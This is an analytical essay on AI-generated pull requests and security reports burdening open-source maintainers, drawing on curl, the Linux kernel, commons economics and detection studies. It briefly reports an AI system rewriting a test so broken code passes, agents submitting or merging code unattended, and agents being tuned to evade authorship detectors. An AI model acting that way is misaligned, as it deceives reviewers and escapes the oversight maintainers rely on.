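The estimated share of agent work depends heavily on what researchers count. *Testing with Coding Agents* found traces of at least one of five agents in 115,771 of 336,041 merged pull requests in Java projects, or 34%. Horikawa and colleagues found agent signatures on only about 6% of commits between June 2025 and August 2026. They studied 1,226 older projects and excluded Codex because their rules couldn't identify its commits. Both figures measure agent activity, not slop, and the Java pull requests had all been merged.

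Samples of human pull requests also contain some work by agents. Ghaleb (2026), in *AgenTag*, found explicit signs of AI authorship in 334 (5%) of 6,618 pull requests that a widely used dataset labels as human. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) checked 200 supposedly human pull requests and found 9 that explicitly credited AI. An automated screen marked another 73 as suspicious.

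### Detecting agents that leave no signature

If agents write differently from people, a detector might recognize them without a signature. Ghaleb removed the explicit markers and trained a model to separate agents' pull requests from human ones. It reached an F1 score of 0.89 out of 1, a measure that falls with both missed agents and false alarms. The score was 0.85 with the title and description alone, and only 0.65 with the code alone. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) had earlier reported a score of 97.2%, but for telling five agents apart, with no human work in the test.

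The 0.89 comes from a test with equal numbers of agent and human submissions. When agents are rarer, a larger share of a detector's flags are wrong. Suppose a detector catches 89% of agents' pull requests and wrongly flags 11% of human ones. If 60 of 1,000 pull requests come from agents, it will flag about 53 of those and about 103 from humans, so about two in three flags will be wrong. If 350 come from agents, about one in five will be wrong.

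Horikawa and colleagues ran into this problem with real commits. Given one agent commit and one human commit at random, their best detector rated the agent's as more likely to be agent-written about 86% of the time. But at the 6% share of agent commits in their data, only a third of the commits it flagged carried an agent's signature. Some of the others may have been unsigned agent work, so the detector could be more accurate than that figure suggests, but a maintainer still couldn't use it to ban anyone. Detectors also did badly on unfamiliar agents. One trained without Claude Code commits did barely better than chance on them.

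Most of the signal that distinguishes agents from humans comes from how they describe their work. In the typical project, Claude Code's commit messages had a median of 73 words, compared with 10 for humans. A contributor who writes the code and asks a chatbot to improve the English could therefore look very much like an agent. An operator could also make an agent less conspicuous by telling it to write short, plain messages.

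None of these methods detects supervision. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* classifies agents as supervised or fully autonomous by product, but a user can ignore the output of a supervised tool or read everything an autonomous one produces. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) gets closer by using a pull request's event history to distinguish who started the work from who approved the merge. This can show that an agent merged its own code, but not whether the person whose account opened the pull request had read that code.

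### People using AI, people forwarding it, and unattended agents

Developers who direct an AI and check its work probably account for a large part of AI-assisted open-source development. In *From Conversation to Contribution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 13,360 conversations between developers and coding assistants, each with about six messages from the developer. Commits followed nearly all of the conversations. Six messages suggest more involvement than a single request, although some may have been little more than "continue". These developers chose to publish their logs, and the heaviest AI use was in smaller, less collaborative projects, so they may not resemble strangers who send patches to matplotlib. For large projects, the best clue is that recurring contributors sent nearly all the extra pull requests in 2025. Recurring contributors are more likely than strangers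 to know the code and to face questions about it later.

Most of the evidence about people who forward an agent's work unread is maintainers' judgment. Lamb believes that most of DataFusion's new pull requests came from short prompts, with little or no human review. Job hunting is a plausible motive, and Neil (2026), another maintainer, calls contributions a kind of currency. Outsiders now send Neil far more pull requests relative to issues, and the issues often include an AI-generated analysis. The many accounts with a single flagged pull request fit with people making one attempt. But an agent like Kai Gritun, which sent about one pull request to each project, would leave much the same record in any single project.

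Unattended agents certainly contribute to open source, but the evidence is limited to individual cases. A small number of operators could be responsible for a large share of submissions, because each agent can send hundreds. There is also little difference between these agents and people forwarding work they haven't read. Lamb gives the example prompt "find and fix bugs in open source projects", and thinks most people who use prompts like this mean well. A person typed the prompt, but an agent that then picks the projects and submits patches without asking is autonomous. Because the difference is small, a ban on autonomous agents is hard to enforce, though *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) found such bans in 13.8% of AI policies. Some of these policies name OpenClaw, a program for running agents.

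There is no sound basis for estimating what share of the AI-generated contributions to a project like matplotlib or DataFusion came from agents acting on their own. Most of the missing evidence is in operators' logs, which could show whether an agent stopped for approval before submitting anything.

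## Is this a tragedy of the commons?

Baltes and colleagues argue that it is. Their argument doesn't depend on how many submissions come from unattended agents, since a bad patch takes up a reviewer's time whoever or whatever sent it. It runs as follows:

1. People gain something by submitting, such as a bug bounty or a busier-looking GitHub profile.
2. Someone else has to check what they submit, and with AI the checking costs far more than the writing.
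3. The checking draws on reviewer capacity, which is limited and shared.
4. Each submission can therefore make sense for the person who sends it, even when all of them together are more than the reviewers can handle.

The herdsman in Hardin's example makes the same calculation. If 100 herdsmen share the pasture, one who adds an animal bears only a hundredth of the damage it does.

The steps about checking and limited capacity are hard to dispute. The evidence that submitters gain is more indirect, and much of it comes from an earlier study by the same researchers, *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026). They searched Reddit and Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, for the exact phrase "ai slop" in September 2025, and sorted 1,154 posts under 15 themes. Claude Code assigned the labels, and one of the researchers checked them all and changed 234.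 Of the 978 posts that fitted any theme, 256 were about the incentives and corporate pressures behind slop, more than for any other theme. The incentives included bug bounties, search rankings and GitHub's contribution graph, which publicly shows how active an account has been.

These are mostly the opinions of people who dislike slop about why other people produce it. Someone who has no complaint is unlikely to use the phrase, and the researchers say their counts don't show how common any view is among developers. Some posts describe workplaces where managers push staff to use AI and colleagues have to review the results. Such a workplace is a weaker case of a commons, because the employer pays both the authors and the reviewers and could tell everyone to slow down.

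Reasonable people can overload a shared resource even when their contributions are correct. On the security mailing list of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, different people ran the same AI tools and correctly reported the same bugs. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable", as Baltes and colleagues recount. Reporting a real security bug is responsible, but the person reporting it usually can't know that others already have.

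### A submission that pays for its sender

A made-up example shows how cheap generation changes the calculation. Suppose a submission has a 5% chance of being good enough to merge. Merging it is worth $20 to the submitter and $100 to the project's users. Reviewing it takes $15 of a maintainer's time, whatever the outcome. The table compares a submission that costs $40 to produce with one that costs 50 cents.

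| Expected gain or loss (illustrative) | Costs $40 to produce | Costs $0.50 to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Submitter's reward (5% of $20) | +$1.00 | +$1.00 |
| Cost of producing it | −$40.00 | −$0.50 |
| **Submitter's total** | **−$39.00** | **+$0.50** |
| Benefit to users (5% of $100) | +$5.00 | +$5.00 |
| Cost of reviewing it | −$15.00 | −$15.00 |
| **Everyone's total** | **−$49.00** | **−$9.50** |

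When a submission costs $40 to make, nobody submits, so the loss in that column never happens. When it costs 50 cents, the submitter expects to gain 50 cents, while everyone together loses $9.50.

In general, if *p* is the chance of a merge, *b* the submitter's reward and *c* the cost of producing the submission, the submitter gains on average when *pb* is greater than *c*. If *B* is the benefit to users and *r* the cost of review, the submission is worthwhile overall when *p*(*b* + *B*) is greater than *c* + *r*. With these numbers, submitters gain from any submission with more than a 2.5% chance of a merge, but only those with a chance above about 13% are worthwhile overall, so the harm comes from submissions between the two thresholds.

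The old cost of writing a patch also kept out good work. A patch that was certain to be merged would have been worth $65 to everyone after all costs, but nobody would have spent $40 to write it for a $20 reward. In practice, people did write such patches, because they needed the fix themselves or enjoyed the work. Some of the patches AI adds to the queue will be useful ones that nobody had time to write before.

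It isn't obvious why people submit real slop, since maintainers merged only 0.6% of the pull requests that Raskin and colleagues collected. At that rate, even a submission that cost 50 cents would pay off only if a merge were worth more than $80. Some submitters presumably overestimate their chances. Others may benefit from submitting even when they are rejected, since platforms reward visible activity, including the number of pull requests, according to Afroz and colleagues. If so, rejecting more submissions won't discourage them.

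But the reward may shrink by itself. If anyone can fill a GitHub profile with AI-generated contributions, employers have less reason to be impressed by one. Something similar has happened with job applications. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on reviewing scientific work, cites Galdin and Silbert's finding that generative AI made tailored applications less useful to employers for identifying stronger candidates. A smaller reward would help maintainers only after submitters noticed the change.

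### How generated submissions crowd out the rest

Each submission also delays the others. Suppose, again for illustration, that a team can review 30 submissions a week and receives 25 genuine ones, so it can review them all. Then 35 generated submissions start arriving each week as well. If the reviewers can't tell the two kinds apart and pick at random, they review 30 of the 60, including only 12 or 13 of the genuine ones. Half of the people who did careful work now wait or hear nothing, although they did nothing differently and the team is reviewing more submissions than before.

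The result depends on how much the generated submissions look like real ones, because plausible submissions take longer to review and so crowd out genuine contributors. If a maintainer could recognize and close each generated submission in a tenth of the usual time, the 35 would take only as much work as three and a half reviews. Adding the 25 genuine submissions brings the total to 28.5, which is still within the team's capacity.

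Busy maintainers are likely to review submissions from familiar names first, in which case most of the genuine submissions left unread will come from newcomers. This may be one reason the merge rate of one-time contributors fell 18% in 2025.

In theory, crowding can cause more crowding. *Will anyone review this paper?* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2025) presents a mathematical model of scientific journals, where unpaid reviewers are also in short supply. In the model, authors submit a paper if their chance of acceptance multiplied by the reward exceeds the cost of submitting, as in the example above. More submissions force editors to overwork their best reviewers or turn to less qualified ones, so reviews become less accurate. Weak papers then have a better chance of being accepted by luck, so more authors submit them.

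Unlike a journal in the model, which has a fixed number of places to fill, a software project can reject everything it receives. The loop would start in open source only if overloaded maintainers began merging more bad code. There is no sign of this in the falling merge rates of 2025, although bad patches that slipped through wouldn't be visible there. Even for journals, Bergstrom and Gross doubt that the process would continue until every author submits everything.

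Reviewing time also renews more reliably than grass. A pasture grazed down to bare soil may grow no grass the next year, but a team that wastes 30 reviews this week can do another 30 next week, unless its members get fed up and leave. Ruin in Hardin's sense would therefore mean maintainers quitting faster than projects can replace them, and nobody has shown that this is happening.

### Maintainers can close the gate

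A project's review queue is open to everyone only because its maintainers choose to keep it open, whereas Hardin's herdsmen had no way to keep anyone off the pasture. Maintainers can turn off outside contributions, and in June 2026 GitHub began letting them limit how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once.

Hardin would have approved of the gate. He wrote that a bank robber treats the bank as a commons, and that society makes arrangements to keep the bank from becoming a commons rather than appealing to robbers' sense of responsibility. If reviewing time works the same way, the simple remedy is for each project to decide how much outside work it wants and turn the rest away.

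Closing also shuts out future maintainers, a delayed harm that Afroz and colleagues call the "rigidity trap". The immediate loss of code may be small. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites research from before AI agents in which casual contributors made up 49% of contributors to popular GitHub projects but wrote under 2% of the commits. The harm from closing therefore depends mostly on how many of those casual contributors would have stayed, which is not known.

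Open source projects have more reason than scientific journals to set sensible limits on submissions. Bergstrom and Gross argue that editors are too reluctant to reject papers without review, because journals often share reviewers and some of the time saved would go to other journals. Most software projects have their own maintainers, so a project that turns away bad submissions keeps all the time it saves.

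The benefit of training newcomers is more widely shared, because a beginner who learns on one project may end up maintaining another. If every project turned newcomers away to save its own time and relied on the others to train them, all of them could run short of maintainers. That would also be a tragedy of the commons, with the projects in the role of the herdsmen.

Adding reviewers without restricting submissions has a drawback, because a shorter wait makes submitting more attractive. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied projects that adopted GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot Reviewer, after its release in February 2025. The tool comments on a pull request within minutes, and a human maintainer still decides whether to merge it. Pull requests rose sharply after projects adopted it, and so did the maintainers' workload.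 Submissions from people later declined, while those from bots stayed high. Reviews got faster for people's pull requests and slower for bots'.

The commons argument predicts this for an open-access resource. If a shared pasture gets more grass, the herdsmen add cattle. But most of the bots in the study were simple programs that follow fixed rules, for example to do routine updates. Only 13 of the 119 were AI agents, and they accounted for 1.7% of all pull requests. Projects usually install such bots themselves, so the extra bot traffic was probably not a flood from strangers.

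### Submitters with nothing to lose

A herdsman who helps ruin the pasture loses his own grazing. Many people who submit AI slop have no such stake in the project, because they don't use the software and won't be around if it fails. Someone contributing to build a résumé can move on to another repository.

Hochberg, Chase and colleagues (2009) applied Hardin's idea to peer review in *The tragedy of the reviewer commons*. They complained that scientists were aiming too high with their choice of journal, collecting rejections and trying again elsewhere, often without fixing the faults that reviewers had pointed out. They suspected that the average published paper had taken up between five and ten reviewers. The scientists overloading the system had a stake in it, because they were also reviewers and needed the journals to work. Hochberg and colleagues could therefore ask them to show their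 papers to colleagues first and to take earlier reviews seriously. A similar appeal is unlikely to persuade someone who has never heard of an open source project's maintainers.

Hardin's prediction of overuse, however, applies at least as strongly to outsiders who have no stake in the commons. One of 100 herdsmen bears only 1% of the damage he causes and ignores it. An outsider bears none, so he has slightly less reason to hold back.

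Whether contributors are regulars or strangers makes a bigger difference to the remedy. Baltes and colleagues base their proposals on Ostrom's design principles, which depend on users agreeing on rules. This makes sense for regular contributors because they often review other people's work too, are worse off when the queue gets longer, and can be reached by a maintainer. A project can't make an agreement with strangers who submit once and leave, so it has to impose its rules on them.

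### Pollution, spam or denial of service

Hardin described pollution as the commons "in a reverse way", with people putting something in instead of taking something out. A factory that dumps waste in a river suffers only a little of the damage and avoids the whole cost of treating the waste. A contributor who submits unchecked code similarly avoids the work of getting it ready for review. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people with experience of code review, and the answers describe what that work involves. Respondents wanted a limited change with a reason for it, evidence that it works, and a person who would answer questions and look after the code later. When those are missing, the reviewer has to make up for them, a burden the researchers call "reviewability debt".

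Pollution describes merged slop particularly well, because the slop stays in the code and causes trouble later. Baltes and colleagues give the example of an AI system that rewrites a test so that broken code passes. If a reviewer misses the change, a maintainer has to track down the fault months afterwards. Slop in tutorials does similar damage, because beginners copy the errors.

Hardin thought property rights could protect a pasture but not air or water, which nobody can fence. For pollution, he wanted laws or taxes that made treating the waste cheaper than dumping it. An open source project can restrict who submits contributions to its queue, so it can use either remedy.

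In the worked example, a tax of about $2.08 per submission would be enough to stop those with less than a 13% chance of being merged and let in the rest. A tax of $15, the full cost of a review, would be too high. The submitter receives only $20 of the $120 that a merged patch is worth, so submitting would pay only with a better than 77% chance of a merge, and the project would lose many submissions worth having.

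Economists have studied such charges for scientific papers, which AI has also made easier to produce. *The Verification Bottleneck* summarizes work by Lopez-Lira and Seyfi showing that well-chosen fees can prevent the losses from a flood of AI-assisted submissions. But a fee also selects for people who can afford it, and many open source contributors are unpaid. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) compares fees with a limit on the number of papers each author may submit. A limit makes authors choose their best work and doesn't depend on what they can pay, but it also holds back anyone with an unusual amount of good work. A limit on pull requests also wouldn't stop accounts that send only one, as at least half of the accounts behind the labeled slop did.

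Slop also resembles spam, which costs almost nothing to send and wastes other people's time. Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated in *The Economics of Spam* that spam cost American companies and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. The harm was about $100 for every dollar of revenue. In the worked example, others lose a total of $10 for every 50 cents the submitter gains, a ratio of 20 to 1.

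Spam filters can throw messages away unread because hardly anyone wants them. Slop is harder to filter. Baltes and colleagues point out that spam serves a commercial or criminal purpose, whereas slop can come from someone who wants to help. Reviewers in Rahman and colleagues' survey didn't reject code just because AI had written it, so even a filter that detected AI authorship perfectly would discard work they would accept. Filtering also favors large organizations. In another version of the spam paper, Reiley and Rao note that economies of scale in blocking spam helped concentrate email among a few providers. If projects came to depend on slop filters, they might depend even more on GitHub.

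Afroz and colleagues prefer to compare the flood to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone sends a website so many requests that it can't respond to its real visitors. This describes the crowding example well, although most people who send slop aren't trying to shut anything down. The comparison also suggests defenses that have been tested on websites. The operators of a website under attack can filter out suspicious traffic, give priority to visitors with a good record, make each visitor pass a small test, or ask a larger company upstream to absorb the flood. As a test, a project might require contributors to explain why a change is needed and what alternatives they tried. That should be easy for a newcomer who has worked on the problem and tedious for someone sending hundreds of patches, at least until agents learn to answer convincingly. The company upstream would be GitHub, which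 can see an account's behavior across many projects. Switching the website off would also stop the attack, but real visitors still couldn't use it. Afroz and colleagues object to closing projects for the same reason.

Denial of service better describes one-off submissions from strangers, because it doesn't assume that the senders care what happens to the project. The tragedy of the commons is a better fit for regular contributors, who benefit from the project, compete for the same reviewers and could agree to send less. Both groups have added to the flood, so a project may well need a different remedy for each.

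### When AI uses the software and nobody visits

AI could also harm open source without anyone submitting anything. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) focuses on people who use open-source software. In vibe coding, a person describes a program and an AI agent builds it, choosing and combining existing packages (ready-made pieces of software). The person may never learn which packages the agent used. They won't read the documentation, report a bug or notice that the developer sells a paid version.

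The paper presents a mathematical model of developers and users. Developers first put work into building a package without knowing how good it will turn out. They then decide whether to publish it, which takes further work on packaging, documentation and maintenance. Users pick a package and use it either directly or through AI. Developers earn a reward for each user, which can be money, reputation or a better job. They keep starting new packages as long as the expected reward makes up for the work.

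AI affects this system in two ways. It raises productivity by making packages easier to use and, since developers build new packages out of old ones, cheaper to develop. It also diverts demand away from developers. In the main version of the model, only direct users bring a reward, so if a share *v* of users switches to AI, the average reward per user falls to 1 − *v* of its old level.

The outcome depends on which channel is stronger. Suppose 70% of use goes through AI. With Koren and colleagues' preferred values for the rest of the model, development becomes about 12% cheaper. The reward per user could then fall by about 11% without reducing the number of developers who start packages, but it falls by 70%. The paper's formulas imply that the number of published packages also falls by 70% and that their average quality falls by about 5%. Users are roughly 36% worse off, even though AI has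 made every remaining package easier to use.

This result depends on the assumption about rewards. The paper also considers a short run in which AI helps open source, because developers use AI but everyone else still uses packages directly. The reward stays the same and development gets easier, so more developers start packages and average quality rises.

The assumption that AI users bring no reward is extreme. Many maintainers are employees whose salaries don't depend on visits to a website, and others write software because they need it themselves. But even if half of the reward didn't depend on how people use the software, the total would still fall by 35%, about three times as much as it could fall in the model without causing a decline. To prevent a decline, about 84% of the reward would have to be independent of use, or each AI user would have to bring in at least 84% as much as a direct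 user.

Those percentages depend on the model's inputs, and the 70% is illustrative rather than measured. No estimate existed of how readily users swap one open-source package for another, so Koren and colleagues took a figure from research on video games. The model also assumes that packages differ only in quality. In practice, many libraries work deep inside other programs and have hardly any direct visitors to lose, while a tool that sells extras through its documentation could lose most of its income.

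Tailwind CSS, a popular toolkit for styling web pages, is a tool of that kind and the paper's main example. Its creator reported in 2026 that visits to the documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%, although more people were using Tailwind than ever. Public questions about Tailwind also declined, as did questions on Stack Overflow generally. This is a striking case of what the model describes, but it's one company with an unusually exposed source of income.

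Software doesn't wear out when more people use it, so open source isn't a commons in Hardin's sense. The resource that runs short is developers' incentive to publish and maintain it. Limits on pull requests would not have helped Tailwind's revenue. Koren and colleagues propose that AI companies pay developers according to how often the companies' agents use each package, much as Spotify pays musicians. They also propose that companies and governments give more in grants.

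The same project could have both problems, with more patches from people who don't use it and fewer bug reports from those who do. The projects that Afroz and colleagues studied showed a similar pattern in 2025, but the figures for issues are too uncertain to count as evidence for the model.

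## Does the burden fall as agents get better?

Security reports are a good test because their quality changed a great deal within a year. Maintainers have to check any report of a flaw that an attacker might exploit, even if they doubt it, since ignoring a real one could leave users exposed. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and leads its development, spent much of 2025 complaining about reports of flaws that didn't exist. By October 2026 these had practically disappeared, as Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop*, but the maintainers had more work than ever.

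### What happened at curl

In 2019 curl began paying for reports of genuine vulnerabilities through HackerOne, a platform that handles security reports. By July 2025 it had paid over $90,000 for 81 such reports. But only about 5% of the reports it had received so far that year were genuine, down from roughly 15% in 2024.

That 5% counts only genuine vulnerabilities, and many of the other reports were not slop. Some described ordinary bugs, and others were bad reports that a person may have written unaided. Stenberg put AI slop at about 20% of submissions in July 2025. His slides from after the bounty closed give a range of 30% to 70%, with a note that the exact rate is hard to assess.

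Each report occupied three or four of the seven people on curl's security team for between half an hour and three hours apiece, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. Eight reports arrived in one week that July. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

AI was already producing good reports too. In August 2025, Google's Big Sleep team sent the first accurate report that seemed to have relied on AI. The following month, security researcher Joshua Rogers sent a list of more than 200 possible problems, found mostly with an AI tool called ZeroPath. The maintainers merged about 50 fixes and dismissed the rest of the list as false alarms or too minor to bother with, but Stenberg was impressed by the quality.

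The curl project stopped paying for reports on January 31, 2026. Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) calls this an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". The project also moved its security reports to GitHub, which Stenberg's *curl security moves again* (2026) calls a mistake. It returned to HackerOne on March 1, without the reward. Later reports were much better. By late April, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), between 15% and 16% were genuine vulnerabilities, slightly above the 2024 level.

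The end of the bounty and the improvement in AI tools came close together, so curl's record alone can't show which got rid of the slop. Removing the money probably discouraged some people from sending reports in the hope of a payout. But in an informal social media poll, maintainers of 27 other projects, including Firefox, Django and Wireshark, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend, and curl's bounty didn't affect what people sent them. Though informal, the poll suggests that better tools were a large part of the reason.

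The number of reports kept rising. On one Thursday in May, curl received 18 reports within 24 hours, which Stenberg compared in his May 18 weekly email to two months' worth two years earlier. Later that month, he wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that the project was averaging more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. For May, the table uses seven reports a week and April's share of genuine reports.

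| Approximate reports to curl per week | First half of 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All security reports | 2 | 7 |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Everything else | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The share of reports that described genuine vulnerabilities tripled, and so did the number that did not. Many of those other reports described real bugs, which averaged about 43% of all reports for much of 2026. Roughly another 40%, or three a week, were duplicates or wrong.

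A correct report also takes longer to deal with than a false one. Maintainers can close a false report once they have shown that the flaw doesn't exist, but when the flaw is real they have to judge how serious it is, write a patch, work out which versions have it and write a public advisory, while keeping in touch with the person who reported it.

Suppose, for illustration, that a false or duplicate report takes two hours of the team's time, an ordinary bug four and a vulnerability twelve. Seven reports in the 2026 proportions would then take about 31 hours, and eliminating the false and duplicate ones would still leave 25. The two weekly reports of early 2025 would have taken about five hours, assuming that all reports except the genuine vulnerabilities were false.

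Better models have therefore removed much of the burden of false submissions at curl. Maintainers also spend time on duplicates, on correct submissions they don't want, and on reviewing the correct ones they do want.

### Duplicates on the Linux security list

The Linux kernel's security list went through a similar change, according to Willy Tarreau, a developer who handles reports there (quoted in Willison, 2026). The list received two or three reports a week around 2024 and about ten a week in 2025, with AI slop accounting for the increase. Since the start of 2026 it has received five to ten a day. Most of these are correct, and the team has had to bring in more maintainers to deal with them.

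Duplicate reports used to be almost unknown on the list, but by April 2026 they were arriving daily. In *Documentation*, a message to the kernel's developers in May, Tarreau (2026) mentioned up to three reports of the same issue within two days. Torvalds complained that people were spending all their time forwarding reports or telling senders that the bug was already fixed.

Better tools can increase the burden by producing more duplicate reports. Suppose a program has 100 bugs and ten people each scan it. If each scan has a 5% chance of finding any given bug, the ten people will send about 50 reports covering 40 different bugs, so 10 are duplicates. If the chance rises to 50%, they will send about 500 reports covering nearly all 100 bugs, and 400 are duplicates. The better tool finds more than twice as many bugs but produces 40 times as many duplicates. People using the same model will tend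 to find the same bugs, which increases the overlap further.

The list was also private, so people reporting bugs couldn't check whether someone else had already reported them. Projects traditionally keep vulnerabilities secret until they have a fix, to avoid helping attackers. Torvalds argued that a bug found with ordinary AI tools isn't really a secret, because other people can find it the same way. The kernel's documented policy is now to report such bugs in public. In the message reproduced in GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great but they're making the security* (2026), Torvalds also asked people reporting bugs to understand the bug and supply a patch.

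Tarreau agreed with most of this but wanted an exception for people whose own skill had led the AI to something unusual. That exception would be difficult to apply because most reporters already thought they had done something exceptional. Tarreau also noticed that AI tools mostly follow the project's written instructions for reporting, so a model could presumably search public reports for duplicates before its user sends another. This only works if the earlier report is public and the user lets the model search.

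The curl project followed with a similar change on October 26, 2026. It now asks people to report less serious vulnerabilities in public, and these make up over 90% of submissions. In a post alongside *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg acknowledged that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws. Public reporting doesn't reduce the work each report needs either, but it lets more people share that work.

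### Correct reports that the project doesn't need

A batch of reports that curl received in November 2026 shows that a finding can be correct but not worth much. The maintainers had enrolled the project in OSS Scanner, a service from the AI company Anthropic that looks for security flaws in important open-source software. Its first email listed 45 supposed vulnerabilities. The maintainers agreed with five of them, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and decided that three weren't bugs. They found the remaining report completely wrong, and its proposed change would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

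Of the scanner's 45 findings, 41 (91%) were real problems, but only 11% were vulnerabilities. The second figure is low partly because curl had recently raised its threshold for calling a minor flaw a vulnerability. Other AI-assisted scans had similar results. A week of work by the security company Trail of Bits in June produced 22 issues, and as of Stenberg's June 12 email, curl was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability.

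Many of the problems involved combinations of settings that no real program is likely to use. Stenberg doesn't think formally announcing such problems protects anyone, but a project can't ignore minor vulnerabilities. Each one it acknowledges gets an entry in CVE, an international catalogue of known flaws. If curl refuses to create an entry for a genuine flaw, the reporter can appeal and someone else can create it. Every entry also makes work for the companies and system administrators who have to decide whether to update their software.

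A better model could use a project's documentation and past decisions to learn some of what its maintainers want. It might find, for example, that curl had rejected similar reports. But some decisions depend on what the maintainers are prepared to support, which may not be written down and can change, as curl's threshold did. Similarly, a model can write a flawless pull request for a new feature that the maintainers don't want to look after for the next ten years.

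### Correct reports that crowd out other work

The reports that curl wanted also kept its maintainers from other work. In June 2026 Stenberg apologized to contributors for not merging more of their pull requests, explaining in a June 5 email that security reports had taken up the time. The earlier crowding example was based on the assumption that generated submissions were mostly bad, but accurate ones can delay other people's work just as easily, and maintainers have less reason to skip them.

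The project then stopped accepting vulnerability reports for the whole of July. In a post alongside his *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), Stenberg writes that the maintainers felt relief within days. They took time off, improved the documentation and reviewed pull requests that had been waiting. He calls the pause "possibly our best project decision in a long while". Open issues and pull requests piled up during the slowdown, but the team later brought them back to normal levels.

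This is better evidence than a complaint about workload, because the maintainers removed one kind of work and described what changed. But it is still one project's account of one month, when people were also on holiday. The pause also only delayed the reports. By early October, curl had 22 vulnerabilities waiting to be announced in its next release, although some would have arrived anyway.

### The benefits of finding more bugs

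False reports only waste a project's time, but the extra work curl's maintainers did in 2026 made its software safer. By mid-November they had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, as many as the project's bug bounty had paid for between 2019 and July 2025. Engineers at Aisle have used the company's AI tools to find 35 published vulnerabilities in curl, more than any other group or person.

AI tools have found many ordinary bugs as well. Three tools, from Aisle, ZeroPath and OpenAI, led to between 200 and 300 fixes in the eight to ten months to May 2026. AI tools can examine code that older tools miss because they don't need a working build of the program. They can also compare code with its comments or with the rules of a network protocol. One of the bugs they found was an obvious memory leak that had gone unnoticed for more than a decade.

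Most of these flaws were minor, but in September 2026 Luna Tong of Anthropic used the company's scanner to find a serious one. A malicious server could, under rare conditions, run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file to it. The maintainers confirmed the flaw within hours and released the next version two weeks early. The flaw was the first since 2023 that the curl project had rated high severity, but Stenberg thought a successful attack was unlikely.

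Attackers can run the same tools, so refusing AI-assisted reports wouldn't keep these flaws hidden. Stenberg estimates that curl has about thirty billion installations, so a fix can protect an enormous number of users, but only a handful of maintainers do the work. An accurate report can therefore be well worth its review time overall and still go to a project that lacks the capacity to review it.

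### Can maintainers' own agents do the reviewing?

Maintainers can also use agents to check submissions. AI review at curl has improved a lot. In October 2025 Stenberg found GitHub Copilot's reviews "mostly underwhelming", and curl didn't use them. By May 2026 the project was using Copilot and Augment Code to review pull requests, and Stenberg thought the merged code would be worse without them.

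People still decide what to merge, and Stenberg finds human reviews much better at keeping a change in line with curl's design. But on complicated changes, the tools often find another problem or two after the human reviewers have no more objections, and more often than not the problem is worth fixing. This improves the code, but someone has to read the extra comments, and people still have to do their own review.

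Agents can help with fixes too. Several of OSS Scanner's reports included patches, and a few of those were almost exactly right. More often a maintainer had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Thirteen days after the first email, 11 of the bugs were still unfixed.

Even delivering the reports took work, because Stenberg had to split one large file into separate entries in curl's public tracker, using "a little scripting and lots of manual fiddling". He spread the entries over several days to spare the team.

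Anthropic runs the scans on its own machines, so curl pays nothing for the computing, but the maintainers' time still costs money. The project has no parent company, and support contracts pay for some people to work on it full-time. Stenberg has asked other companies that depend on curl to contribute too. The July pause might have encouraged them to sign up, since paying customers kept their support throughout, but no new customers did.

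A project can also save reviewers' time with a simple automatic rule, as tldraw does by closing every pull request from outside contributors. A rule like that doesn't require an agent to judge the code, and it rejects good patches along with bad ones. Replacing a reviewer with an agent is much harder, because the project has to trust the agent's decision enough not to check it.

### When automated review would end the shortage

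If agents did three-quarters of the work on each report, curl's 31 hours a week in the example above would fall to about eight. But reports have increased four- or fivefold since 2024. Another increase of that size would bring the total back up to about 35 hours, and maintainers would spend all of them on work the agents couldn't do.

The saving would last only if agents closed some submissions without a person confirming each decision. False reports and exact duplicates are the easiest place to start, because an agent can often run a test or find the earlier report. But if an agent wrongly dismissed 1% of genuine vulnerabilities, a project with 81 a year would miss about one annually. That might be tolerable for a minor flaw but not for a serious one. A public record of rejected reports would make such mistakes easier to catch, provided someone reviewed it.

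Accepting code automatically would save more time and carry more risk. Curl's maintainers take responsibility for everything they merge, and Stenberg wants to understand most of the program so that he can fix it and make good decisions about it later. If agents merged changes that nobody understood, the review queue might get shorter but leave the debugging for later. Very reliable agents could do the debugging too, but then they would be maintaining the project while people set its direction.

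The shortage would also ease if tools ran out of bugs to find. In *Significant raise of reports*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN, rgmoore (2026) quotes Tarreau's hope that people are now reporting bugs faster than developers write them, and so are clearing a long backlog. For example, a project with 1,000 hidden bugs that adds five a week and fixes 25 would clear its backlog in 50 weeks. After that, it would have only five new bugs a week to deal with. Checking code with AI before merging it, as rgmoore recommends, would lower that number, but developers who use AI to write much more code could raise it again.

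Early evidence from curl is mixed. In May 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had held back from general release because it was so good at finding security flaws, found only one vulnerability and about twenty other bugs. Earlier tools had found far more, and Stenberg thought new bugs were slowly getting harder to find. But the serious HTTP/2 flaw emerged four months later, and in November OSS Scanner found 41 real problems at once. A better model can find bugs that earlier ones missed, so the backlog may keep growing even as maintainers work through it. In late October Stenberg didn't expect the reports to slow down for at least several months.

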